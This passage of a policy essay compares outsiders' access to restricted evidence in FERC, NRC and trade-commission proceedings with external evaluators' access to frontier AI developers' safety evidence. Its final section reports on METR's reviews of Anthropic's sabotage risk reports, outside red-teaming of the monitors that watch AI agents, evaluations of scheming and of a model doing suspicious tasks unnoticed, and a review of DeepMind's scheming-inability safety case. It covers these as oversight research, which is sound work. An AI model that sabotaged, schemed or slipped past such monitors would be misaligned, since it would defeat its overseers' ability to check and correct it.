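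Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, worried that outsiders would now struggle to get evidence in merger reviews. In a statement that appears in Benton's *Court Vacates FCC Third Party Contract Decision*, the group pointed out that it is hard to prove a document is necessary before reading it. FCC commissioner Michael O'Rielly was relieved, because he thought disclosure would certainly have caused irreparable harm (*Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly on D.C. Circuit's Decision*, 2015).

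Public Knowledge's point would be decisive if outsiders always had to prove necessity themselves, but in this case the FCC had to prove it, because the agency had decided on its own initiative to open the contracts. The FCC had also already read them. An agency in that position can explain which question the documents are needed to resolve and why a summary would be inadequate. The ruling also interpreted only the FCC's own policy, which the court left the agency free to change. It does not impose the same test on the NRC or FERC, and FERC used a balancing test in the Venture Global dispute.

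The immediate effects were small. Comcast had abandoned its deal two weeks earlier, and the FCC could still use the contracts to review AT&T's.

### What the trade commission's breach record shows

The programmers in the CBS case had also argued that protected documents sometimes leak. The Washington Legal Foundation (2015), a legal group that commented on the ruling, called improper disclosures very rare but noted that one document released by accident was still online.

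Better evidence comes from the US International Trade Commission, which investigates unfairly priced or subsidised imports and imports that infringe patents. Companies in these cases file prices, costs and designs, which their opponents' lawyers and experts read under protective orders. The commission has reported on breaches every year or two since 1991, most recently in its *Summary of Commission Practice Relating to Administrative Protective Orders* (2024), which covers the 2024 fiscal year. In these trade cases, though, most of the readers are commercial lawyers who appear before the commission regularly, and a leak usually costs a company money rather than exposing a plant to attack.

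| Fiscal year in which the commission finished the case | Cases in which it found a breach | Most serious penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | Warning letter |
| 2021 | 1 | Private reprimand |
| 2022 | 10 | Private reprimand in nine, warning letter in one |
| 2023 | 9 | Private reprimand in all nine |
| 2024 | 4 | Private reprimand in all four |

The table counts cases by when the U.S. International Trade Commission finished them, and some of the breaches were several years old, so the jump in 2022 does not necessarily mean that readers became careless. In its 2021 summary, the commission announced a faster procedure for deciding breaches and penalties in one step, which may have helped it clear a backlog.

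Most of the 25 cases were clerical accidents. In 15 of them, someone put protected material into a public filing, often by missing a footnote or filing the wrong version. In four others, someone sent files to unauthorised people or gave them access, through an email, a link, an invoice or a badly configured server. In two, consultants or staff started reading protected material before the commission had approved them, and in another two, protected material resurfaced in a different case. In the last two, a lawyer disclosed a secret in open court, and a consultant put one on a slide that was shown at a public hearing, among other places.

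Some of the mistakes were basic. One firm hid confidential text by turning it white, then filed a PDF from which anyone could recover it. In another case, none of the 18 lawyers responsible for a document noticed a confidential footnote before the firm filed it. Adding reviewers does not seem to help much if each assumes another has checked.

Only one case involved conduct that the U.S. International Trade Commission found was not inadvertent. According to its 2023 summary, lawyers used protected evidence in a related court case four months before they finished negotiating permission. They also gave it to a junior colleague who had not signed the order. The firm then mistakenly filed one exhibit publicly, after the other side had refused to let the firm use it. Even these lawyers wanted an advantage in litigation rather than publicity.

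The number of breach cases is low compared with the workload of the U.S. International Trade Commission, which completed 165 investigations in the 2025 fiscal year. If the total was similar in 2022, the worst year in the table, there was about one breach case for every 16 investigations that year. The comparison is rough because some investigations involve no protected evidence and others have dozens of readers. The commission does not publish the number of people who signed, so no one can calculate the risk per reader.

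The figures also leave out leaks that nobody detected. In 14 of the 25 cases, an opponent, another party or the commission's staff noticed the mistake before the people responsible did. They could do so because most of the mistakes were in documents they could see. If a lawyer tells a client a competitor's price in conversation, there is no document for others to check. Even visible leaks can last a long time. The U.S. International Trade Commission reported in 2022 that 79 exhibits had stayed on its public website for about 15 months, until a lawyer in an unrelated case opened them.

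On this record, vetted readers do leak, mainly through carelessness when they prepare public documents. A second check of each public filing would prevent many of these leaks. The record contains no deliberate leaks, which is somewhat reassuring, but the commission is least likely to discover leaks of that kind.

### The 2014 substation disclosure

The most damaging disclosure connected with FERC seems to have come from a different group. After gunmen damaged a California substation in April 2013, FERC's staff modelled which substations an attacker would need to destroy to black out the country. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the result in March 2014 but did not publish the list of critical sites.

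FERC produced the analysis itself rather than receiving it as evidence from an applicant, so this was not a case of an intervenor breaking a protective order. The Energy Department's inspector general found that FERC should have classified the analysis, and reported in April 2014 that federal and industry officials might have received it in uncontrolled settings. A fuller report in January 2015 found that FERC's staff had handled and shared such analyses inconsistently, without making sure anyone had properly assessed how sensitive they were.

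An agency that vets outsiders strictly can still leak a secret through its own briefings. One episode weakens the assumption that excluding intervenors keeps a document safe, particularly if the agency has no list of who already holds it, though it can't establish that officials leak more often than intervenors do. In the FAST Act of December 2015, Congress required FERC to have sanctions for its own commissioners, staff and agents who knowingly and wilfully disclose CEII without authority.

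### Penalties

The penalties for a breach depend on the type of information and on who the reader is.

| Information | Penalties for the reader |
|---|---|
| SGI | Civil fines; up to two years in prison for a wilful violation, or up to 20 if the person meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation |
| CEII from the Coordinator | Loss of access, suspension from appearing before FERC, and possible civil or criminal penalties |
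| Material under FERC's model order | A breach violates an order of FERC, and the company can also seek its own legal remedies |
| Trade commission evidence | Warning, private or public reprimand, loss of access, a ban from practice for up to seven years in import injury cases, and referral to prosecutors or a professional body |

The penalties for mishandling SGI apply to anyone who holds it, not just licensed companies. The Atomic Energy Act sets the maximum civil fine at $100,000 per violation, and the NRC has raised that to more than $300,000 to adjust for inflation. Violating a board's order on SGI can lead to the same civil and criminal penalties as violating the regulations.

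For most readers, losing access is the more realistic threat, though it would matter little to a retired engineer who joins one case out of concern for a local dam. Lawyers are the easiest readers to discipline, because a professional body can take away their license to practice. The trade commission makes use of this by generally requiring consultants in import injury cases to work under a lawyer's direction, unless the consultants appear before it regularly. The consultants remain responsible for their own breaches, but the lawyer has a strong reason to supervise them.

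The trade commission has consistently held that someone who never signed a protective order cannot breach it, although it can take other action against that person for good cause. It therefore requires clerical staff in import injury cases to sign an acknowledgement. FERC's model order instead makes the supervising lawyer responsible for clerical staff who have not signed, which saves paperwork but could leave FERC with a weaker case against a secretary who deliberately leaks information.

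The trade commission can also punish the party, by striking its evidence from the record or, in patent cases, drawing conclusions against it. These penalties discourage a client from pressing its lawyer for secrets, but they would be harsh on a community group whose expert made an honest mistake. The group might lose its whole case over a document it was never allowed to read.

In practice the commission is lenient. None of the 25 cases ended in a ban, a public reprimand or a referral to prosecutors. The commission keeps the names of those it investigates confidential unless it issues a public sanction or finds disclosure necessary. As a result, a company usually can't find out whether an expert who wants to read its files has mishandled someone else's.

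Some leniency is justified because a lawyer who expects to lose the right to practise might delay reporting a mistake. The sooner the commission hears of a mistake, the fewer people see the secret, and it treats prompt reporting as a mitigating factor. In one 2023 case, a lawyer called as soon as the other side pointed out an unredacted filing, and the commission took the document down five hours after it had appeared.

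## Using protected evidence in a hearing and in court

Much of what a critic writes about a protected document needs protection too. A contention that describes a gap in a plant's guard force would help an attacker about as much as the security plan would. The critic therefore files it under seal, and only the judges and the other parties' cleared representatives can read it.

### From sealed contention to redacted decision

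Sometimes it is unclear at first whether a filing contains protected information. In a 2024 case, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff consulted the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) about information in the proceeding, and proposed redactions so that the licensing board could rule on the contentions without waiting for FERC's answer.

The board hears argument on a sealed contention in a closed session. If it admits the contention, the parties exchange documents, then file written testimony and rebuttals. At the closed hearing, witnesses answer questions in front of people cleared to hear the evidence. Each side then files proposed findings, and the board writes a sealed decision. It announces the result in a short public notice and later publishes a redacted version of the decision.

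Before giving a spoken ruling in the Catawba reactor case, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission board checked its wording with a classification adviser to avoid disclosing Safeguards Information (SGI).

The Catawba case followed older rules that let lawyers question witnesses under oath before the hearing and cross-examine them during it. Since 2004, the judges have asked most of the questions in most NRC hearings, and the parties can only suggest questions. A critic must therefore persuade the judges that a question is worth asking, which is harder if its importance depends on a fine detail of a security plan.

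FERC decides most of its cases on written filings, so a critic usually submits protected evidence in a non-public version of her comments rather than at a closed hearing.

### Catawba: the fight over access

In February 2003 Duke Energy asked the NRC to let it test four assemblies of mixed oxide (MOX) fuel at its Catawba plant in South Carolina. MOX fuel contains plutonium as well as uranium, and the test was part of a US-Russian programme to dispose of surplus plutonium from nuclear weapons. The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League, the citizens' group that opposed the plan, reported that Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, said Duke planned to store about 80 kilograms of plutonium, enough for 10 to 20 bombs.

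Until Duke loaded the fuel into a reactor, the plant would fall into Category I, the NRC's strictest security category. The only other commercial sites in that category were two factories that handled highly enriched uranium. Duke asked for exemptions from some of the rules on worker clearances, searches, physical barriers and armed response teams. It argued that the fuel was a poor target for thieves because each assembly was over 12 feet long and weighed about 1,500 pounds, and extracting the plutonium would require an elaborate process.

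Blue Ridge's two authorised readers, Lyman and its lawyer, Diane Curran, already held security clearances. After the board issued a protective order in December 2003, they read Duke's security plan for the fuel. They then asked for the security orders the NRC had sent to reactors after the attacks of September 2001, which included details of the attackers a plant must be able to repel. Curran argued that without the orders she would have to guess what standard Duke had to meet.

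The board granted access to the SGI in those orders but not to classified documents. The staff appealed, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2004) reversed the board on 18 February 2004. The commissioners held that a reader has a need to know only if the information is "indispensable", and that wanting it for context is not enough. They told boards to give "considerable deference" to the staff's judgements about access, and to release as little as possible when overruling them. They also cancelled an order that would have let Curran and Lyman attend a closed meeting between the staff and Duke.

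The commissioners reasoned that Catawba already had to comply with the general orders, so the case concerned only the extra security for the MOX fuel. This reasoning is not fully convincing, because whether three extra guards are enough depends on how many attackers they must stop, and Blue Ridge could not see that number. Curran told a reporter that the Commission had "tied one hand behind our backs", according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Fight over Duke Energy Fuel Test Pits Security, Disclosure*.

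Blue Ridge filed its security contentions on 3 March, two weeks after the ruling. In April the board issued a sealed order admitting one that challenged the exemptions. In July the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (2004) rejected another, which would have held Duke to the tougher standards the NRC had imposed on the two factories after the 2001 attacks.

### The challenge to Lyman's expertise

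In June 2004 Blue Ridge asked for more documents to prepare for the hearing. The staff refused because they did not accept Lyman as a security expert. He had passed the background check and had been reading SGI in the same case for six months, but the need-to-know test also covers whether a reader is able to use the information.

On 25 June, the judges and all the parties' lawyers questioned him in a closed session. He had little tactical experience of guarding a nuclear plant, but he had a doctorate in physics, had spent three years at Princeton studying the safety and security of nuclear materials, including MOX fuel, and had briefed US intelligence bodies on related subjects. In another *Memorandum and Order* (2004), the board found that he could ask "appropriate probing questions" and help it decide the case. It noted that he had been straightforward about what he did not know.

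The staff appealed again, and the Commission suspended the ruling while it considered the appeal. On 29 July, five weeks after the dispute began, it upheld the board and told the staff to finish deciding which documents Blue Ridge needed, as the agency's Secretary, Annette Vietti-Cook (2004), recorded in *Staff Requirements*.

Most people with tactical experience of guarding reactors have worked for plant owners, their contractors or the government. If the NRC's ruling had required that experience, few groups in this or other cases could have found an expert willing to testify against a plant.

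Access disputes continued through the autumn. Duke wanted Blue Ridge to explain how an attack might succeed. According to an August order from a Nuclear Regulatory Commission board, Blue Ridge replied that it would need to know how many guards would respond, what weapons they had, and how long they would take to reach their positions. The board ordered Duke to provide two disputed procedures, but it sometimes ruled against Blue Ridge, for example by upholding the staff's refusal to share a revision of the security plan.

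In October the Commission reversed a board ruling that would have given Blue Ridge two classified documents. These contained guidance on protecting Category I factories, and the commissioners considered that guidance irrelevant to a reactor. They added that there was "no rational reason" for Catawba's security to differ significantly from its existing level. Blue Ridge objected that the Commission had decided the main issue before the hearing. The Commission denied this in its December *Memorandum and Order* (2004), saying that the remark concerned access to the documents and that the board would decide whether Duke's measures were adequate.

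### The closed hearing and its four conditions

The hearing took place from 11 to 14 January 2005. Duke presented testimony from five witnesses, the NRC staff from six, and Blue Ridge from Lyman alone. The transcript is about 1,500 pages long, and all of it is SGI.

One dispute was over the NRC's public regulations, which require a Category I site to be able to stop thieves who can operate as "two or more teams". Duke and the NRC staff thought preparing for two teams was enough, while Blue Ridge argued for at least three. The board decided that Duke had to be ready for both two teams and more than two, since otherwise a company could choose the easier threat. It also found that Duke had not shown it could stop more than two teams.

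On 3 March, before the board ruled, the staff issued the licence amendment and the exemptions. The board's sealed decision followed a week later. According to the redacted version, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Partial Initial Decision* (2005), the board approved the exemptions on four conditions:

- Duke had to change a security procedure for everyone, including guards, while the fuel was at risk of theft.
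- Before receiving the fuel, it had to run tabletop exercises and mock attacks to show that it could prevent a theft.
- It had to monitor part of the site or its equipment continuously until it had loaded the fuel.
- It had to put its procedures for receiving and guarding the fuel in writing, and ensure that all armed responders were dedicated to protecting it.

Nobody appealed, but in April the Commission decided on its own initiative to review the conditions. Duke had complied with all four by then, so Blue Ridge argued that the review was pointless. It also argued that the conditions made Duke's promises enforceable, but saved its detailed defence of them for its reply brief. The commissioners criticised this tactic but still read the brief.

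On 20 June the Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (2005) disapproved all four conditions. The commissioners thought the board had overestimated how attractive the fuel would be to terrorists. They also found that Duke had shown its guards could defeat both attacks Blue Ridge had described. They said the board had not needed to interpret the rule on attackers, and that in future boards were to refer such questions to the Commission.

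Blue Ridge had offered the two attacks as examples of weaknesses, mainly because Duke asked for them, and had said they were not a definitive test. Defeating two attacks devised by an outsider with incomplete information does not show that a plant could defeat a better-informed attacker. But the commissioners could read the whole sealed record, which may contain stronger evidence that Duke's security was adequate.

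The hearing therefore produced four licence conditions, which the Commission removed a little over three months later. Duke had already met them by then, so the hearing probably had some practical effect, though Duke might have taken some of the same steps anyway. An undated account by the Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League correctly credits the League's contention with bringing about the board's ruling.

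### What the public could read

The board published its redacted decision on 18 April, 39 days after the sealed one. The judges had consulted the parties and the classification adviser about what to remove. They replaced the protected text with rows of the letter X, sometimes adding a label such as "discussion of Catawba security force".

A reader can follow the legal argument about teams of attackers, learn which exemptions Duke wanted, and see why the board accepted Duke's background checks on workers. The redactions cover Blue Ridge's attack scenarios, most of the evidence about whether the guards could stop a theft, and parts of the conditions. One condition required Duke to monitor something continuously, but the public doesn't know what.

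Because the Commission's June order is public, the commissioners did not discuss the conditions in detail. The public knows that three judges and the commissioners disagreed about the same evidence, but cannot tell who was right. Curran and Lyman might have an informed opinion, but they could not support it publicly without revealing SGI.

### Diablo Canyon and the *Weinberger* precedent

In a dispute over the Diablo Canyon plant in California, the NRC refused to hold a closed hearing on sensitive evidence. Pacific Gas and Electric wanted to store used reactor fuel there in steel and concrete casks. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group, argued that the NRC first had to study the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on the casks.

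The argument rested on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to consider the significant environmental effects of a proposed action and tell the public that they have done so. The NRC refused to consider terrorism in its environmental review. It called an attack too "remote and speculative" and said a public process was the wrong place to discuss sensitive security information.

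The most important precedent on secrecy is *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981). The US Navy had built bunkers in Hawaii that could hold nuclear weapons, but would neither confirm nor deny that it planned to keep any there. Local opponents wanted a public study of the environmental risks, and an appeals court ordered the Navy to write one that assumed it would store the weapons. The Supreme Court reversed that order. It held that the Freedom of Information Act limits what the National Environmental Policy Act requires an agency to disclose, and that this information was exempt. If the Navy did plan to store the weapons, it would still have to study the environmental effects, but it could keep the study secret. No court could check whether the Navy had done so, because it did not have to reveal whether it had such a plan.

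In June 2006 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the NRC could not refuse outright to consider terrorism under NEPA. Judge Thomas, writing for the court, used *Weinberger* to show that secrecy limits what an agency must publish but does not excuse it from studying the risk. The court also held that the NRC had to let the public contribute information even if the public could not see the agency's own. It suggested that a limited proceeding based on *Weinberger* might be appropriate.

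The staff then studied the risk and concluded that an attack would have no significant environmental consequences. Mothers for Peace thought the staff had overlooked an attack with incendiary missiles, which could pierce a cask, set fire to the metal around the fuel and spread radioactive caesium. When the commissioners heard the dispute in 2008, the staff's lawyer said the staff knew of this type of attack and that it did not change their conclusion. But she would not discuss which attacks they considered credible, according to the press report *Nuclear Agency Weighs Attack Threat at Plants*.

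Mothers for Peace wanted access to the staff's sensitive evidence in a closed hearing. Its lawyer, Curran, had already read SGI under a protective order a few years earlier while representing Blue Ridge. The Commission refused to share the evidence and accepted the staff's conclusion.

On 15 February 2011 the Ninth Circuit upheld the refusal in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The question was whether NEPA proceedings require the NRC to share sensitive information in a closed hearing when FOIA exempts it from disclosure (Thomas, 2011). The court held that the refusal was neither arbitrary nor otherwise unlawful, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary (2011). This time *Weinberger* supported the agency's position, because NEPA gives the public no right to information that FOIA exempts and so gave the group's cleared representatives no right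 to see it in private.

The two decisions are consistent, because the 2006 ruling had said only that a limited proceeding might be appropriate. Together they required the NRC to study the risk of terrorism and listen to outsiders, but not to let outsiders check its work. Mothers for Peace could describe an attack and be told that the staff had considered it, but could not find out whether the staff had considered it properly.

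The 2006 victory also did not apply nationwide. In 2009 the federal appeals court for New Jersey and nearby states disagreed with the Ninth Circuit and let the NRC renew a reactor's licence without studying terrorism under NEPA.

### What made access useful

Both groups had trouble obtaining the standard the NRC used to judge security. At Catawba, Curran and Lyman could read Duke's security plan but not the orders describing the attackers it had to stop. At Diablo Canyon, the NRC staff would not say which attacks they considered credible. The NRC has good reason to guard this information, because it may apply to every plant in the country. But a critic who cannot see it may spend months preparing arguments about an attack the standard doesn't cover.

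Curran and Lyman had Duke's plan before they wrote Blue Ridge's security contentions, so they could challenge specific exemptions. But the staff issued the licence amendment before the board ruled. When Blue Ridge asked the Commission to review the staff's finding that the change posed no significant hazards, the Commission said its rules did not allow such requests.

Access to the sealed files would have been of little use to Blue Ridge without an expert. Lyman also brought in evidence from outside those files. After the hearing, he found a speech by a former energy secretary that cast doubt on the staff's claim that MOX fuel needed less protection. The board added the speech to the record but gave it little weight. Blue Ridge also replaced its partial copy of a government report on theft risks with a fuller version that anyone could use.

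The licensing board helped Blue Ridge most by ruling independently of the staff. It accepted Lyman, ordered the release of documents that the staff or Duke wanted to withhold, and imposed conditions that both opposed. But the commissioners could overrule the board and had already expressed opinions on the security issue. In the Diablo Canyon case, the commissioners decided whether outsiders could see evidence that their own staff had produced. A judge outside the agency might have reached the same decision, but the losing side would have had less reason to suspect bias.

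### Who pays for the critic

Neither agency funds its critics. Congress has barred the NRC from funding intervenors since the early 1980s, and a 1992 appropriations law made the ban permanent. An intervenor must pay for its own lawyer and expert, including the time they spend arguing about access. If each worked 400 hours at $250 an hour, they would cost the group $200,000. Blue Ridge could rely on a scientist from another non-profit, but many local groups have no such ally.

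Restricted evidence makes this problem worse because only cleared readers can work on it. A group cannot post the evidence online for comments or ask uncleared volunteers to read it, as it could with an open file, and it cannot show potential donors what the cleared readers have found.

Section 319 of the Federal Power Act has allowed FERC to compensate intervenors since 1978. FERC can pay reasonable fees for lawyers and experts if the intervenor contributed substantially to the approval of a position it advocated, the proceeding is significant, and participating without payment would cause significant financial hardship. However, FERC has never issued the rules it needs to make these payments. The 1992 ban may also be an obstacle, since the same annual appropriations laws fund both agencies. In 2021 FERC set up an Office of Public Participation, which helps people understand and use its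 procedures but does not pay their costs.

Even if FERC used this power, a group would have to raise the money first and could recover it later only if it won. Under the same rule at the NRC, Blue Ridge might have qualified for reimbursement after the board's decision in March 2005, then lost its claim in June, when the Commission removed the conditions. It would be fairer to reimburse intervenors whose evidence helped the judges decide, whichever side won. Such a system can work, since California's utilities regulator pays intervenors for substantial contributions to its decisions, and the utilities bear the cost.

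### *NRC v. Texas* and the right to sue

A critic who never becomes a party may also lose the right to challenge the licence in court. The Supreme Court ruled this way in *NRC v. Texas* in June 2025. The NRC had licensed a private company to store used nuclear fuel in west Texas. Texas had commented on the agency's draft environmental study but had not tried to intervene. Fasken Land and Minerals, a local landowner, had tried to intervene, but the NRC rejected its contentions. Both challenged the licence in a federal appeals court, which cancelled it.

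The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. The Hobbs Act, which governs court review of NRC licences, allows only a "party aggrieved" to bring a challenge. The majority held that this means the applicant or someone the NRC has admitted as an intervenor, and that sending comments is not enough. The three dissenting justices thought Texas and Fasken had participated enough to count as parties.

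A person whom the NRC refuses to admit to a hearing can still ask a court to review that refusal. Fasken did so separately and lost. In such a case, the court decides only whether the NRC was entitled to reject the person's contentions, not whether the licence is lawful.

A critic who is refused protected evidence may be unable to get a court to consider what it shows. Suppose the staff refuse to let an expert read a withheld accident analysis, and the board then rejects her contention as too vague. She can ask a court to review the rejection and argue that the staff should have given her access. But she cannot ask the court to decide whether the accident analysis supports the licence, even if another document later reveals an error in the analysis.

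The safest response is to include at least one contention that relies entirely on public documents. Blue Ridge did this at Catawba. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission order, the board admitted it as a party on 5 March 2004 based on three contentions unrelated to security, and admitted its security contention only later. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, another group in the case, had all its contentions rejected and never became a party, so under the 2025 ruling it could not have challenged the licence amendment in court. A public contention gives a critic only limited protection, because courts usually consider only the objections that a party has raised with the agency.

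Party status is easier to get at FERC, where an intervenor does not need an admissible contention. The greater risk there is leaving an argument out of a request for FERC to reconsider, as the East Tennessee customers did.

### Whether closed hearings are worth the cost

Applicants and agencies argue that these hearings cost a great deal and change very little, and the Catawba case partly supports them. In its decision, the board listed 20 of its own orders on discovery, access and related disputes, along with six Commission decisions. More than a year passed between the first protective order and the closed hearing. The NRC staff were reviewing Duke's security throughout, and by May 2004, eight months before the hearing, they had concluded that the exemptions were acceptable. In the end, no condition remained on the licence.

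In its February 2004 ruling, the Commission also warned that each extra reader makes a leak more likely, even if the readers have clearances and do their best to follow the rules. Adding two careful readers raises the risk only slightly if hundreds of guards, officials and contractors already know parts of a plan.

Intervenors can answer that much of the burden came from the other side's efforts to limit access. The staff filed the appeals over the security orders and Lyman's expertise, and lost the one about his expertise. Blue Ridge added to the burden by requesting documents it did not get and seeking reconsideration after it lost. But the disputes delayed Duke's project little, if at all, because the staff issued the amendment without waiting for the board.

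They can also point out that three judges, two of them technical experts, heard four days of evidence and decided that the exemptions were acceptable only with further precautions. The staff had approved the exemptions without those conditions. The Commission later disagreed with the judges, who may have been wrong, but their concerns were not necessarily trivial.

The intervenors have the stronger case on this evidence, though one hearing is not enough to show how often outsiders find something that agency staff missed. The number of conditions left on a licence is also a poor measure of a hearing's value, because it does not count precautions that a company takes before the judges rule, or reflect the value of having a critic test the evidence thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

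## How outsiders see unpublished AI safety evidence today

A critic who wants to see a frontier AI developer's unpublished safety evidence has to ask the company, and has no licensing judge to appeal to if it refuses. Most outsiders who see this evidence are external evaluators, people or organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety claims. They work under contracts instead of protective orders. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers negotiate these contracts case by case and the public rarely sees the terms. Developers can also substantially influence what evaluators examine, when they examine it and what they publish.

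An evaluator's access to unpublished evidence depends on the task. Someone testing a model usually sees the least, a reviewer of a written risk report sees more, and someone examining a whole company needs the most.

### Testing a model

Evaluators typically give a model questions and tasks to find out whether it has dangerous abilities, such as planning a cyberattack. The developer usually chooses the evaluator from a small field. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists several specialists, including Apollo Research, which looks for scheming, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which measures how well models carry out substantial tasks. Governments test models too. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and its US counterpart has voluntary testing agreements with developers.

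These testers often have only "black-box" access to a model, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). They can send the model prompts and read its output, sometimes including the reasoning it writes out before answering, but they cannot examine its internal workings. They also get limited technical information, which they often can't verify, and days rather than weeks to do the work. Apollo and the UK institute, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a tester finds no dangerous ability in that time, the model may have none, or the tester may have needed more time to draw one out.

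An evaluator's contract with the developer determines what the evaluator can publish. Reuters saw one that can bar the evaluator from reporting confidential information without the developer's consent. If they disagree about what is confidential, the developer has the stronger position because it can decline to invite the evaluator back. METR reduces its dependence on developers by refusing payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research*, but it still needs the access and computing credits they provide.

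Some tests examine a company's safeguards instead of its models. METR's *Updates* page describes two from 2026. In the first, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company. In the second, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both found new vulnerabilities, which is good evidence that outsiders can find problems a developer's own staff have missed.

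### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Reviewing a risk report is closer to what an intervenor does with a licence application. The developer argues in writing that its model is acceptably safe, the reviewer reads the full argument, and the public reads a redacted version. Anthropic has let METR review several of its reports in this way.

The first, in October 2025, covered sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had no duty to commission a review. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for obligations the company might later have under its own safety policy.

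For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read the redacted and unredacted reports side by side, read a draft of Anthropic's internal review, looked at sample test data and interviewed key employees. Early on, they asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions their assessment would depend on. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers.

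Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions, and METR applied four tests:

- the scope and nature of the redactions;
- whether the company's stated reasons for them were sound;
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's interest in transparency;
- whether the hidden material affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

The third test resembles the balancing that the NRC applies to trade secrets, but the NRC can reject a company's request for secrecy, while METR could only give its opinion. METR found the redactions justified but asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted information about how its models differed, and the company added some detail to the public report. METR relied partly on this redacted information when it agreed that the conclusions also applied to a later model, Claude Opus 4.1, so readers without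 access have to trust METR on that point.

METR published two more reviews in the first half of 2026. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covered the risk that this model or a weaker one could cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research.

| | Pilot report, October 2025 | Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Automated research, May 2026 |
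|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished material METR saw | Full report, internal review, sample test data, answers from staff | Full report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Internal review, some monitoring results, details of a staff survey |
| Redactions in Anthropic's report | A small amount of technical detail | Five passages | None submitted for comment, but much of the evidence was unpublished |
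| METR's view of the redactions | Justified on balance | Acceptable, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage | Did not assess what Anthropic left out |
| METR's view of the conclusion | Agreed that the risk was low | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |

The 2026 reviews show that access can correct a factual error. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five initially gave answers suggesting that it could or might. After following up with them, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In March METR accepted that all five had changed their answers, although it worried that the follow-up had pressured them. For the next review Anthropic sent more detail,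 which showed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. According to METR (2026), Anthropic had miscounted the missing response as a negative one.

The error concerned only one response, but nobody could have found it in the published report. METR still did not see everything, because Anthropic gave it only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

Private answers also led METR to drop or soften some of its criticisms. It had doubts about an automated scan of Anthropic's training exercises for any that might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the exercises but said people had checked those for anything worrying, and METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor. In another exchange, Anthropic told METR that a test of the model's ability to carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed had methodological problems,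 and the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR said that the redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions about Opus 4.6. Public evidence mattered more. By March, people had been using the model for weeks without a major incident, and METR said it would have been less confident without that record. In May, it said that with only the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating an important field of research. A reviewer working before a model's release would not have evidence from public use, so they would need more evidence from the developer to reach the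 same conclusion.

Both 2026 reviews took place under a mutual non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked METR's text before publication. The company could redact sensitive information, and METR could tell readers about any redactions. METR reworded one minor point in the March review to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training, and the May review had no redactions. Anthropic could also have vetoed either review, but it didn't. It had let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR said it wanted to limit this power to redactions in future.

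METR and Anthropic discussed disagreements in a shared chat channel and in comments on documents, with no neutral person to settle them, and METR then published the objections that remained. It also published two versions of each 2026 review, one of the report it first received and one that took account of Anthropic's revisions. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the first. Publishing both versions is good practice because readers can see which weaknesses the company fixed after an outsider pointed them out. In the sabotage review, Anthropic's revisions led METR to remove two significant issues and six minor ones.

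In October and November, METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to provide some independent oversight of the company, could have requested an external review of that report but had not done so when it came out. A request from the Trust would have made the choice of reviewer somewhat more independent of the company.

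### Reviewing DeepMind's safety case from the published text

Six people reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a document they chose themselves. They had no access to confidential information, so DeepMind had nothing to redact. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

The reviewers used a structured method to compensate for their lack of access, which *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes in detail. Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns. The team then checked its scope and logic, built its own model of the system, and identified four ways the system could cause severe harm. Finally, the team weighed DeepMind's evidence and developed three arguments against the main claim. Two members each checked a different branch of the argument for flaws, then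 criticised each other's work.

Some of the problems the reviewers found were gaps in DeepMind's explanation. They could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide whether to deploy the model or had written it only as research. The safety case also did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. A short conversation with the right employee might have answered both questions.

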